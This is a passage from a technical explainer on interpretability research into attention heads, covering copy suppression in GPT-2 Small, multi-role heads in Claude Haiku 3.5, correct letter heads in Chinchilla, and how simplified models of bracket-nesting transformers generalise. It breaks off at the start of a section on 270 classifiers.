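Here W_E contains the code for each token, and MLP₀, the first layer's MLP, rewrites those codes. W_U, the unembedding matrix, converts a residual stream vector into logits. McDougall and colleagues included the first MLP because later components in GPT-2 Small use the rewritten codes more than the originals. Deleting the originals after this MLP lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

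Each column shows how the head changes every logit when it attends to one token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that same token, and would be positive for a copying head. For head 10.7, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "their" and "the". McDougall and colleagues suggest that there is little to suppress for these words, because seeing "the" once is no reason to expect it again.

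The QK table replaces W_OV with W_QK and compares a predicted token with each token the head could attend to. The researchers represented a prediction of "love" with the token's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. For 95.72% of tokens, the head's strongest match was the predicted token itself.

GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U, so this result might only mean that the head attends to earlier copies of the current token. To test this, the researchers used the current token's rewritten code as the query. The matches became much weaker, which suggests that the head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to produce. Head 3.0, one of the duplicate-token heads in the name circuit, showed the opposite pattern, with stronger matches for the current token.

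These percentages include tokens so rare that a large sample of text might not contain them. But the calculation assumes that each vector carries information about a single token. In a real text, ten layers have written to the residual stream before head 10.7 reads from it, and the vector at "and" may hold several competing predictions along with information about grammar and topic.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much this simplification matters. They took completions for which the head was especially useful and kept only the part of each attended token's vector that matched its rewritten code. The head's attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and it fell by a median of 0.09. The median fall was 0.06 with a more realistic approximation, which ran the earlier layers but stopped them from bringing in information from other words. Simplifying the query in a similar way also caused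 large drops in many cases.

### Evidence from text

The other evidence comes from running the model on OpenWebText, a dataset built to resemble GPT-2's training data. McDougall and colleagues tested the OV half on pairs of positions where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

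This is close to the 84.70% from the weights, but that figure counts every token in the vocabulary equally. The text figure counts tokens more heavily if the head often attends to them, so a common noun, which may appear thousands of times, can affect it much more than a rare word fragment.

The head also suppresses tokens related to the one it attends to, which the three-step description leaves out. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but another token was suppressed more. In nine out of ten of these cases, that other token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". The researchers suggest calling the behaviour semantic copy suppression.

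They tested all three steps together on a sample from the 5% of completions where the head did the most to reduce loss. These completions accounted for half of its total benefit. A completion counted as copy suppression if one token from the earlier text met three conditions:

- it was among the ten most likely next tokens at the head's input;
- it was one of the two tokens to which the head attended most;
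- it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The first condition was measured with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a vector partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. All three conditions were met in 80% of the sampled completions. In one of these, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head suppresses a third "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

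The 80% figure comes only from cases where the head was most helpful, so it does not describe the head's behaviour across ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that the head worsened the prediction on almost as many completions as it improved, which was typical of heads in the last few layers. They needed a separate test that included the completions where the head did harm or had little effect.

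### Keeping only copy suppression

For that test, the researchers removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, they could remove some tokens' contributions entirely and only part of others.

At each position, the QK part of this ablation keeps only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranks as most likely to come next, and replaces the others with their averages. The OV part keeps only the component of each token's contribution that lies along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if this component lowers the token's logit. In the proverb, the head can still lower the logit of "love" because it attends to "love", but it can't use this contribution to raise the logit of an unrelated word.

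The researchers then measured the KL divergence from the original predictions, averaged over OpenWebText. D_CSPA is the average divergence with only copy suppression preserved, and D_MA is the average after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The score is

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

A score of 1 means copy suppression reproduces the head's effect perfectly, and a score of 0 means keeping only copy suppression is no better than removing the head. For example, if removing the head caused an average divergence of 0.1, a score of 76.9% would mean the copy-suppression version still caused an average divergence of 0.0231.

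| Test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| OV part only | 81.1% |
| QK part only | 95.2% |
| Both parts | 76.9% |
| Both parts, on the 1% of completions where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |

This part of the test, which gave 95.2%, is lenient because it keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter. It therefore doesn't test whether the account of attention can predict those weights. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the unembedding direction of each candidate token. This recovered just 25% of the effect, even though they left the OV half unchanged. They raised the figure to 61% by including closely related tokens and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

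In their post, McDougall and colleagues call this incomplete understanding of the query the project's main limitation. For a long time, they believed that the head mainly read the predicted token's unembedding direction, because they had run only experiments that supported this view. Changing the query directly showed that the head also relied on something else.

The researchers also applied the same kind of ablation to other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but many of the others scored above 50%, so a score of 50% would not have been good evidence that a head mainly suppresses copying.

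The result also depends on the measure of the effect. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. If the correct next token has a tiny probability and the head lowers it further, the loss can change a lot while the divergence hardly changes. The researchers therefore also calculated two scores using loss. The score based on the average change in loss was 82%, but it allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. The score based on the size of each change, regardless of direction, was 45%.

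### The unexplained part

Some of the remaining 23.1% is probably copy suppression that the ablation fails to preserve. The OV part projects everything onto the attended token's own direction, so it only partly preserves the suppression of "prison" when the head attends to "prisons". The QK part removes contributions from predicted tokens that fall just outside the top 5%. The rest could come from tokens that the head promotes, or from some unrelated function it performs.

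The failures of the stricter attention test give some support to the first explanation. Of 6,000 cases, 57 still diverged from the original model by at least 0.1 after the improvements. In 39 of these, the model had attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than one would expect in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues infer that their method missed cases of copy suppression involving such words. But they also write that the test "clearly shows that L10H7 [head 10.7] has other important functions", which remain unidentified.

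A head with only one role would be unusual in GPT-2 Small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveys all 144 of the model's heads. The researchers trained separate models to break down the attention layers' outputs into recognisable features, then inspected the features most closely associated with each head. Only 14 heads seemed plausibly to have a single role, though such counts depend on how broadly one defines a role. The researchers classed head 5.10 as having several roles because it responded to unrelated contexts, but noted that one could also describe it as a general context head. These results don't settle the case of head 10.7, which could have a dominant role and several minor ones.

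McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be. In the proverb, suppression stops "love" from being the top prediction, but in the name sentences "Mary" remains the top prediction. The three-step description is correct in both cases, but it does not predict this difference.

### What happens when the copying heads are gone

Copy suppression helps to explain self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, whose prediction of "Mary" had been triggering the negative heads. Without the name movers, the negative heads had less of a prediction to suppress, so they lowered "Mary" less, which accounts for part of the compensation.

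McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the logit difference before and after the ablation. If x_c is component c's contribution before and y_c its contribution after, its share of the repair is

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers every component after the name movers. Suppose a negative head reduces the difference by 2 before the ablation and by 0.5 afterwards. It never favours the right answer, but it still adds 1.5 to the repair. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the repair.

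The researchers checked the cause by replacing the name movers' signal to the negative heads with one from sentences with unrelated names. Head 10.7's average attention to "Mary" then exceeded its attention to the first "John" by only 0.08, and for head 11.10 the gap almost disappeared. Backup name movers, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend to it more and copy it.

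Even on this well-studied task, the predicted token's unembedding direction does not fully explain the attention of head 10.7. The researchers split the name movers' influence on this attention into a part along the unembedding direction for "Mary" and a part perpendicular to that direction. The perpendicular part was slightly more important, and they don't know what it represents.

### Rare behaviour in an average

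Like a faithfulness score, the effect-explained score is an average, so a rare failure barely changes it. Suppose that on one token in 100,000, head 10.7 does something unrelated to copy suppression, and that its effect there is ten times its average effect. The behaviour's share of the total effect is

(1 / 100,000) × 10 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Missing this behaviour entirely would lower the effect-explained score by about 0.01 percentage points, for example from 76.90% to 76.89%, both of which round to 76.9%. A behaviour of the same strength would have to occur on one token in 1,000 to lower the score by a full percentage point.

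Looking separately at the completions where the head matters most helps only a little. They are 1% of all completions, so even if they included every instance of the behaviour, only one in 1,000 of them would show it.

Inputs that the training distribution would almost never produce contribute practically nothing to the average score, whatever the head does on them, so a high average is almost no evidence about how the head behaves on those inputs. This limits how far the 76.9% can support one of the hopes behind the work of McDougall and colleagues, who argue that understanding mechanisms could help predict behaviour on off-distribution and adversarial inputs as well as on the kinds of text that occur in training.

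The evidence from the weights supports that hope better, because it does not depend on how often a token occurs. It gives some reason to expect that if head 10.7 attends strongly to a rare noun in a strange document, it will lower that noun's logit. It is harder to predict whether the head will attend to the noun, because that depends on the part of the query the researchers do not understand. The random-token result also supports the hope, but only for one kind of unusual input.

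### True and false statements in the prompt

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested head 10.7 on prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat "Indonesian" or give the answer it learned. Ortu and colleagues had earlier identified 10.7 and 11.10 as the GPT-2 heads that most favoured the true answer.

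The statement available to copy in these prompts is always false, so they can't show whether the heads suppress false statements or suppress copying. Campregher and colleagues separated the two explanations by putting the true answer in the first sentence. Heads that suppress copying should still suppress that answer, while heads that suppress falsehoods should not.

In both versions, the researchers multiplied the attention that the two heads gave to the stated answer by a factor α. With false statements, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts at α = 1, the normal setting. This rose to 5,032 at α = 5 and 5,274 at α = 10. With true statements, strengthening the heads made GPT-2 less accurate, as copy suppression predicts. It gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10.

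When the heads suppress the copied word, the prediction that replaces it need not be correct. The heads don't seem to supply the facts themselves. In 62.3% of the prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the true answer. At α = 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts. On the others, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time, and 45% of the time it gave neither the true answer nor the stated one.

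Copy suppression also persisted when Campregher and colleagues changed the wording. Replacing "Redefine" with openings such as "Repeat" or "Pretend the following is true" did not change which answer the heads favoured. The researchers also combined three sentence patterns in nine ways. Strengthening the heads to α = 5 increased the number of true answers in every combination, though the size of the increase varied greatly. When both sentences began with "Many people know", the count rose from 10 to 2,990. When only the first sentence began that way and the second had the usual form, it rose from 1,928 to 6,988.

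These tests modify both heads together, so they do not isolate the effect of head 10.7. Strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to ten times mostly left the model repeating the false answer, so amplification alone does not explain the effect. But multiplying attention weights by five or ten can push them well outside their normal range, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the two heads' effect than for its strength in an unmodified model.

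### Suppression appears late in training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how suppressing heads develop, using training snapshots of Pythia models. They mainly used the Mary-and-John task and models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. For a period early in training, all three models tended to score the repeated name higher than the right one. In the 160-million-parameter model, the share of prompts on which the right name scored higher fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

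Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads that copied the repeated name during this period. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name reduced the preference for the wrong answer. They also traced back through training the head that most suppressed the repeated name in the fully trained model. In the smallest of the three models, this was head 8.9.

| Point in training | Attention from the last word to the second "John" | Direct effect on John's score |
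|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

To test whether the changes in this head mattered, they copied its fully trained weights into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The average logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, 35% of the way to its value at the end of training. In the two larger models, the same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

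Copying therefore developed before suppression in these models. This fits one explanation McDougall and colleagues proposed for negative heads, that they form to correct earlier layers' tendency to repeat words, but does not prove it, since Dahiya and Blondin did not establish why copying comes first. Unlike 10.7, these heads help the model at the task, because they lower the wrong name's score. The researchers chose them using name sentences, which leaves open whether they suppress copying across ordinary text.

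The temporary failure also shows that a model's average loss on training text can improve while the model does badly on a particular task. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the 160-million-parameter model's loss on a fixed sample of text from its training corpus fell at every measured point, from 3.73 to 2.68. It was falling even at step 2,000, when the model chose the wrong name more than two thirds of the time.

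## Heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, from narrow tasks to broad text

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small suppresses copying on very different kinds of input, but some components are less consistent. In 2026, Luger and colleagues studied how two heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, which earlier Anthropic studies had described on a single task, behave on a broad range of text. They found that one head has two further functions unrelated to the first, while the other seems to have one function that is much broader than the original task.

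### Earlier warnings from smaller models

The problem had already come up in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined what its individual neurons encode. BERT's last layer turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They found the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values, then looked for something those sentences had in common.

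The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed by dataset. In Quora, they were questions about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, they reported events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. The description that fit each dataset failed on the other two. This was typical of the neurons studied, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

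The annotators found shared patterns for 80% of neurons, but also for 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a neuron's top sentences can change topic between datasets without the neuron having two or three functions. A shared topic is therefore weak evidence that a neuron encodes it, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking on several datasets.

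There is better evidence that head 1.4, in the four-layer transformer with the docstring circuit, has several real jobs. In one part of a docstring prompt it acts as an induction head, and in another it attends to the last few tokens. Follow-up work in 2023 sorted about five million of its attention patterns, taken from 5,000 training texts. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, but many patterns fitted none of the simple categories. In code, for example, the head often attended from the start of an indented line to the start of a more deeply indented one.

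The researchers then wrote prompts for three of these behaviours. At the position where the behaviour occurs, they forced the head to attend only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Right predictions, head intact | Right predictions, attention redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a bigger indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 100% | 80% |

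Redirecting the head's attention at other positions had much less effect. All three behaviours therefore help the model, at least on prompts written to bring them out. The researchers learned little about how the head implements them, so it is unclear whether it has three separate mechanisms.

### The line width head

Emails, chat logs and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break in such a text, a model has to work out how long the lines are, how much of the current line is full, and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Haiku 3.5 does this. Some early heads attend from each line break to the one before it and help to compute the number of characters in between. (The researchers also noticed that certain symbols from code can distract heads of this kind, and used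 this to predict errors.)

HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues built, displays the texts on which a head is most active and marks which tokens attend to which. For one of the line width heads, it revealed three behaviours:

- At a line break, the head attends to an earlier line break.
- At the end of a year, it attends to the beginning. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
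- In a long word, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Few of the examples that the researchers looked at fell outside this list.

Behaviours that look different to a reader could still be one behaviour to the head. Years and long words, for example, both involve a later piece of something that the tokenizer has split, so a single rule might cover them. To check, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most:

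1. They collected the pairs of tokens for which the head writes its largest outputs.
2. For each pair, they recorded the head's query at the attending token, its key at the attended token, and the output it writes.
3. They ran PCA on the queries, keys and outputs separately, and plotted the first few components.
4. They coloured each point by behaviour, using simple rules about the tokens. A pair counts as a year, for instance, if a three-digit number attends to a "1" immediately before it.

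The colours formed separate clusters in all three plots, although the PCA had no access to the rules that determined them. The head's queries, keys and outputs all differ between the three behaviours. If the head processed years and long words in the same way, we would expect their clusters to overlap in at least one plot.

Clusters are only indirect evidence. PCA picks out the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that affect attention. The output plot is weak evidence by itself, because a head that only copies also writes different vectors for different tokens. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, and are fairly confident in this hypothesis because the token patterns agree with it. They have not done a more direct test, which would be to construct three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original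 head's output.

They also chose this head because its behaviours separate so cleanly, so it can't tell us how often other heads have several jobs.

### No strong attention after 1986

The description of the year behaviour sounds complete, and the attention patterns suggested that it covers every year from 1000 to 1999. Splitting the attention score into pairs of features suggested the same, since a feature for the token "1" at the attended position interacted with a feature for the particular three digits at the attending position.

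Luger and colleagues then varied only the year in a prompt. The head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986, but not for 1987 or later.

The two earlier methods were unlikely to reveal this because both start with cases in which the head attends to something and explain those. When the head fails to link "1" and "994", there is no strong attention for a researcher to notice.

The exception covers only 13 of the 1,000 years, so a test on a few dozen years picked at random could easily miss it. But documents surely mention 1994 far more often than 1194, so the exception matters more in ordinary text than its share of the years suggests. The paper does not explain the cut-off. The researchers varied the year in a single prompt, so the cut-off might fall elsewhere in other contexts.

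### The answer selection head

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked Haiku 3.5 what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model chose B, and a fairly small set of heads carried that letter to the answer. The researchers found that these heads attended to option B because of a "correct answer" feature there, and attended more strongly when other features, at the end of the prompt, indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. Weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B and strengthening it at another option shifted the model's answer.

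They named each head for its role on the prompt being studied, and cautioned that they did not expect this to be its only role on a broader range of text.

When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. Such questions are a small part of the data, so a whole head devoted to them would be of little use to the model. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which the researchers say is typical of middle-layer heads. PCA did not help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

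The features were more informative. Besides multiple-choice questions, the researchers looked at examples such as a dialogue between two speakers and a function that classifies the sentiment of a text. In each case, the attended position had a feature that marked the content there as relevant, and the attending position had a feature for being about to produce such content. The OV half copied the attended content, much as in an induction head. The researchers therefore propose, more broadly, that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

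But the features differed in each case. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one function, or several that happen to follow the same template.

To find out, Luger and colleagues examined how the head's weights transform these features. Let f and g be the directions of two features in the residual stream, and let W_K be the matrix that turns residual stream vectors into the head's keys. One can compare

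cos(f, g) with cos(W_K · f, W_K · g)

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They took the "correct answer" feature as f and looked for the features that were closest to it after multiplication by W_K. These features also marked content as relevant, but in contexts other than multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream they were nearly at right angles to the "correct answer" feature, so other components can tell them apart easily. The head's keys, however, are similar for all of them. The query side gave the same result.

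By contrast, when the researchers repeated the analysis with one of the line width head's features for years, the closest features were all about years. This is another reason to think the head handles years separately from long words.

Luger and colleagues conclude that the answer selection head probably has a single job, but say they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and, more fundamentally, have no description of the job precise enough to test. If they had one, a person or another model could check thousands of texts and record every case that does not fit. The description "content already marked as relevant" is too loose, because almost anything a head attends to is relevant in some sense.

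### Correct letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had studied similar heads in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They used questions on six topics from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and picked out 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter's score. The heads they found most interesting, which they named correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit.

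Their main aim was to learn what information guides the attention. They split each query and key into its average over many prompts and a remainder specific to the prompt:

q · k = (q̄ + δq) · (k̄ + δk)

Only one of the four terms in this product, δq · δk, carried significant information about which option was right. Three dimensions were enough to represent the remainders δq and δk. With everything else removed from the queries and keys, the heads performed as well as before on normal questions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron.

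Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the labels should not matter. To check this, they changed the prompts and tested the compressed heads again.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
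| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | The compressed heads recover a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla does the task badly, and the heads seem not to contribute |

With random letters, the queries and keys mostly pointed in the same directions as before but were shorter. The researchers concluded that the three dimensions partly encode position in a list and partly encode something specific to A, B, C and D. The description "attends to the Nth item" is therefore incomplete, but a researcher who used only standard questions would have had no reason to doubt it.

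The test with numbers is weaker evidence about the heads because the model itself struggled with it. The researchers informally observed that the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers, although the information they would have copied from them seemed intact. If so, the failure was in the QK half, which was also harder to describe for induction heads and for head 10.7.

These tests varied the format of the questions, but all of them were multiple-choice. The researchers got largely the same results on artificial questions that ask which option matches a given word fragment. They write that they have no evidence about what the heads do in text prediction generally, and that the heads might implement some broader behaviour that includes this one. The answer selection head in Haiku makes a broader behaviour more plausible. But Haiku is a different model, and the two accounts differ on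 what guides the attention. For Chinchilla it is a place in a list, and for Haiku it is a mark of correctness.

### The same-set suppression head

Luger and colleagues also studied a middle-layer head that mostly attends between the names of places, people and sports teams. In one text, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This counts against the natural guess that the head links things that belong together.

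The researchers wrote some sentences with one item out of place. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who did not play for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in one country, when only four are. An example might be "Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Paris are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

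The head's weights show the same rule. The researchers compared each country's query with the keys of various cities, after subtracting the averages. The mean cosine was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine of 0.17. The head thus turns a mild similarity into a strong opposition and so attends less to members of the same set. (This is different from copy suppression, in which a head attends to a word and lowers its score.)

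On ordinary text, the rule was much harder to see. Some of the head's most active examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

That last case turned out to fit the rule. The largest contribution to the attention score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The text had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit, and a head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features into the vector at "a".

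The researchers tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

| Place | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | Median of 0.27 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 is good evidence that the mismatch between the two countries matters, but the mismatch doesn't explain everything. If it did, the other African countries should have scored about as high as Ivory Coast. Their median is more than three times Zambia's value but less than a third of Ivory Coast's.

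The example also reverses the roles in the constructed sentences, because the place that does not fit is now the country attending rather than the city it attends to. Luger and colleagues think the constructed sentences isolated one narrow case of a broader behaviour. They think their rule covers only part of what the head does with places, and covers that part incompletely.

The 98% measures how well the rule works on sentences designed to test it, so it can't be compared with the 76.9% for head 10.7, which comes from ordinary text. The evidence for the rule also covers only where the head attends, not what it writes or how the model's predictions would change if the head were removed.

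For all the heads in the study, the researchers looked at one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed any behaviour that depends on tokens competing for attention, like that of the heads in Shlegeris's four-string language.

### Two ways a narrow description misleads

| Head | Narrow description | On broad text | What is wrong with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line width | Links one line break to an earlier one | Also links the parts of years and of long words | It leaves out unrelated jobs |
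| Answer selection | Finds the right option in a multiple-choice question | Seems to find content marked as relevant | It names one instance of a broader job |
| Same-set suppression | Attends from a country to a foreign city | Fits some examples and not others | Unclear |

Olah drew a similar distinction for neurons when he argued about induction heads, and the Haiku heads are concrete examples of it. Nobody would predict from line breaks that the line width head becomes active at "776", so the only way to find out is to look at other kinds of text. For the answer selection head, replacing "the right option" with "the relevant content" gives new, checkable predictions about sentiment labels and dialogues.

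It is not always clear whether a description leaves out other jobs or is merely too narrow, because a vague enough phrase can describe several jobs as one. A broad job could also look like several narrow ones. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* found few single-role heads in GPT-2 Small, but it relied on features that each write in a single direction. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods divide some behaviours among many features, because a head that copies whatever it attends to writes in many directions. On the other hand, they found the line width head without much searching and expect that there are more like it.

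Other researchers can now look for them. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced public HeadVis displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The researchers found the same-set rule by typing in their own sentences, but the code that Anthropic released does not include that option.

### Several jobs without superposition

Researchers often explain polysemantic components by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has units. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, because polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause.

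Luger and colleagues argue that an attention head can have several jobs without any superposition, because of how it writes its output. An MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, w, and its activation a determines only how much it writes:

output of a neuron = a · w

Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 3 for both poetry and dice. It writes 3w in both cases, so later components can distinguish the two only by also using the outputs of other neurons.

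A head, by contrast, writes in a direction that depends on the token it attends to. The line width head could write information about years in one direction, long words in a second and line widths in a third. A later component that reads only the first direction would then receive only the information about years. If there are enough directions, each job can have its own. The separate clusters in the head's outputs fit this account but do not prove it.

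The researchers go further and say that a polysemantic neuron, unlike a head, involves superposition by definition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* offers what looks like a counterexample. A small network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

x · y = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4

and approximating the two squares with its neurons. Some of these neurons respond when either x or y is large, so they appear polysemantic, yet the network has only two quantities to represent and enough room for both. The disagreement is mostly about the word. Luger and colleagues count it as superposition whenever one needs other neurons to tell a neuron's meanings apart, while the post requires more features than dimensions. On either definition, a head can do several unrelated things without it.

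No one yet knows whether the line width head uses superposition. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some jobs are spread across several heads, so that no single head shows the job clearly, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. If such jobs exist, a researcher who examines one head at a time could miss them, no matter how broad the range of text.

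## Parenthesis classifiers and the rules they follow on unseen strings

Luger and colleagues had no list of the rules that the Haiku heads might be following when they tested the heads on new kinds of text. With a small model trained on an artificial task, researchers can write down the candidate rules in advance and construct inputs on which the rules give different answers. They can also keep those inputs out of the training data, which nobody can guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. The small model's answers to these held-out inputs show which rule it follows out of distribution.

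Strings of parentheses work well for this. Suppose a model reads a string of opening and closing parentheses and has to accept or reject it. Write d(j) for the depth at position j, which is the number of openings minus the number of closings among the first j symbols. For a string of n symbols, the model might learn either of two rules:

- **Counting:** accept if d(n) = 0, so that there are as many openings as closings.
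- **Nesting:** accept if d(n) = 0 and d(j) is never negative, so that every closing parenthesis has an earlier opening one to match.

The string `())(()` has three of each symbol, so the counting rule accepts it. Its depths after each symbol are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. By the third symbol, closings outnumber openings, so the nesting rule rejects the string.

Every string that passes the nesting rule also passes the counting rule, so the rules disagree only about strings with equal numbers of each symbol in an order that breaks the nesting rule. A training set without such strings fits both rules, just as ABBA sentences fit both the first-name rule and the unrepeated-name rule. In the parenthesis case, though, the experimenter knows exactly which inputs the training set is missing.

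### A simplified head that matches the model only on familiar strings

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a related task, predicting the next symbol in strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. Each model had two layers with one attention head per layer. The first head appears to compute the depth at each position. The second uses the depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, whose type determines which closing bracket can come next.

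People who interpret a head often study a simplified version of its queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues ran the models with simplified versions of the second head in place, to see whether the predictions stayed the same. They tried three simplifications:

- **Fewer dimensions.** Using singular value decomposition, the researchers keep the few directions that account for most of the queries and keys, and discard the rest.
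- **Clusters.** The simplified head replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention.** The simplified head gives all its attention to the token with the highest score.

The researchers fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needs no data. They tested the models on three kinds of string. A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their types.

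| Test strings | Original model | Simplified versions |
|---|---|---|
| Structures from training, with other bracket types | Perfect accuracy | Close to the original; with only four of the head's 32 dimensions, nearly 100% of predictions match |
| New structures, nested no deeper than in training | Almost perfect accuracy | Fewer dimensions and clusters depart considerably from the original and do worse; one-hot attention still matches |
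| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Fewer dimensions and clusters depart from the original and do worse; one-hot attention does slightly better |

The model handles new structures almost perfectly, but a researcher who trusted the four-dimensional head would have expected it to struggle with them. The one-hot version overestimates the model, but only on deep nesting, so a simplification can pass one out-of-distribution test and fail another.

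The strongest directions in the queries and keys help explain the failures. One of them encodes whether the depth is odd or even. The simplified heads kept this information but lost some of the finer differences between depths, so when they attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions from the right one. On familiar strings, which were also short, the coarse information was mostly enough.

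Friedman and colleagues say the gaps might shrink if researchers fitted the simplifications to more varied strings. But they note that the method would still discard a feature that matters for generalization if it accounted for little of the variation in the vectors. Lieberum and colleagues had similarly reduced Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads to three dimensions, and that simplification also worked less well when the letters changed.

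Friedman and colleagues also found the gap in a more natural setting. They trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one head at a time. Predictions stayed the same more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The largest effect came from a head that behaves like an induction head. When the next character belonged to a word that had already appeared, simplifying this head left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unseen language. These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

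Other shifts produced no clear gap. These included Java functions with deeper nesting and a task of translating instructions into commands, where the new inputs used a familiar verb in unfamiliar combinations. Friedman and colleagues suggest that gaps are larger when a prediction depends on attending to one exact place, as in copying a variable name, and smaller when several nearby cues point to the same answer.

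### 270 classifiers that agree on familiar strings

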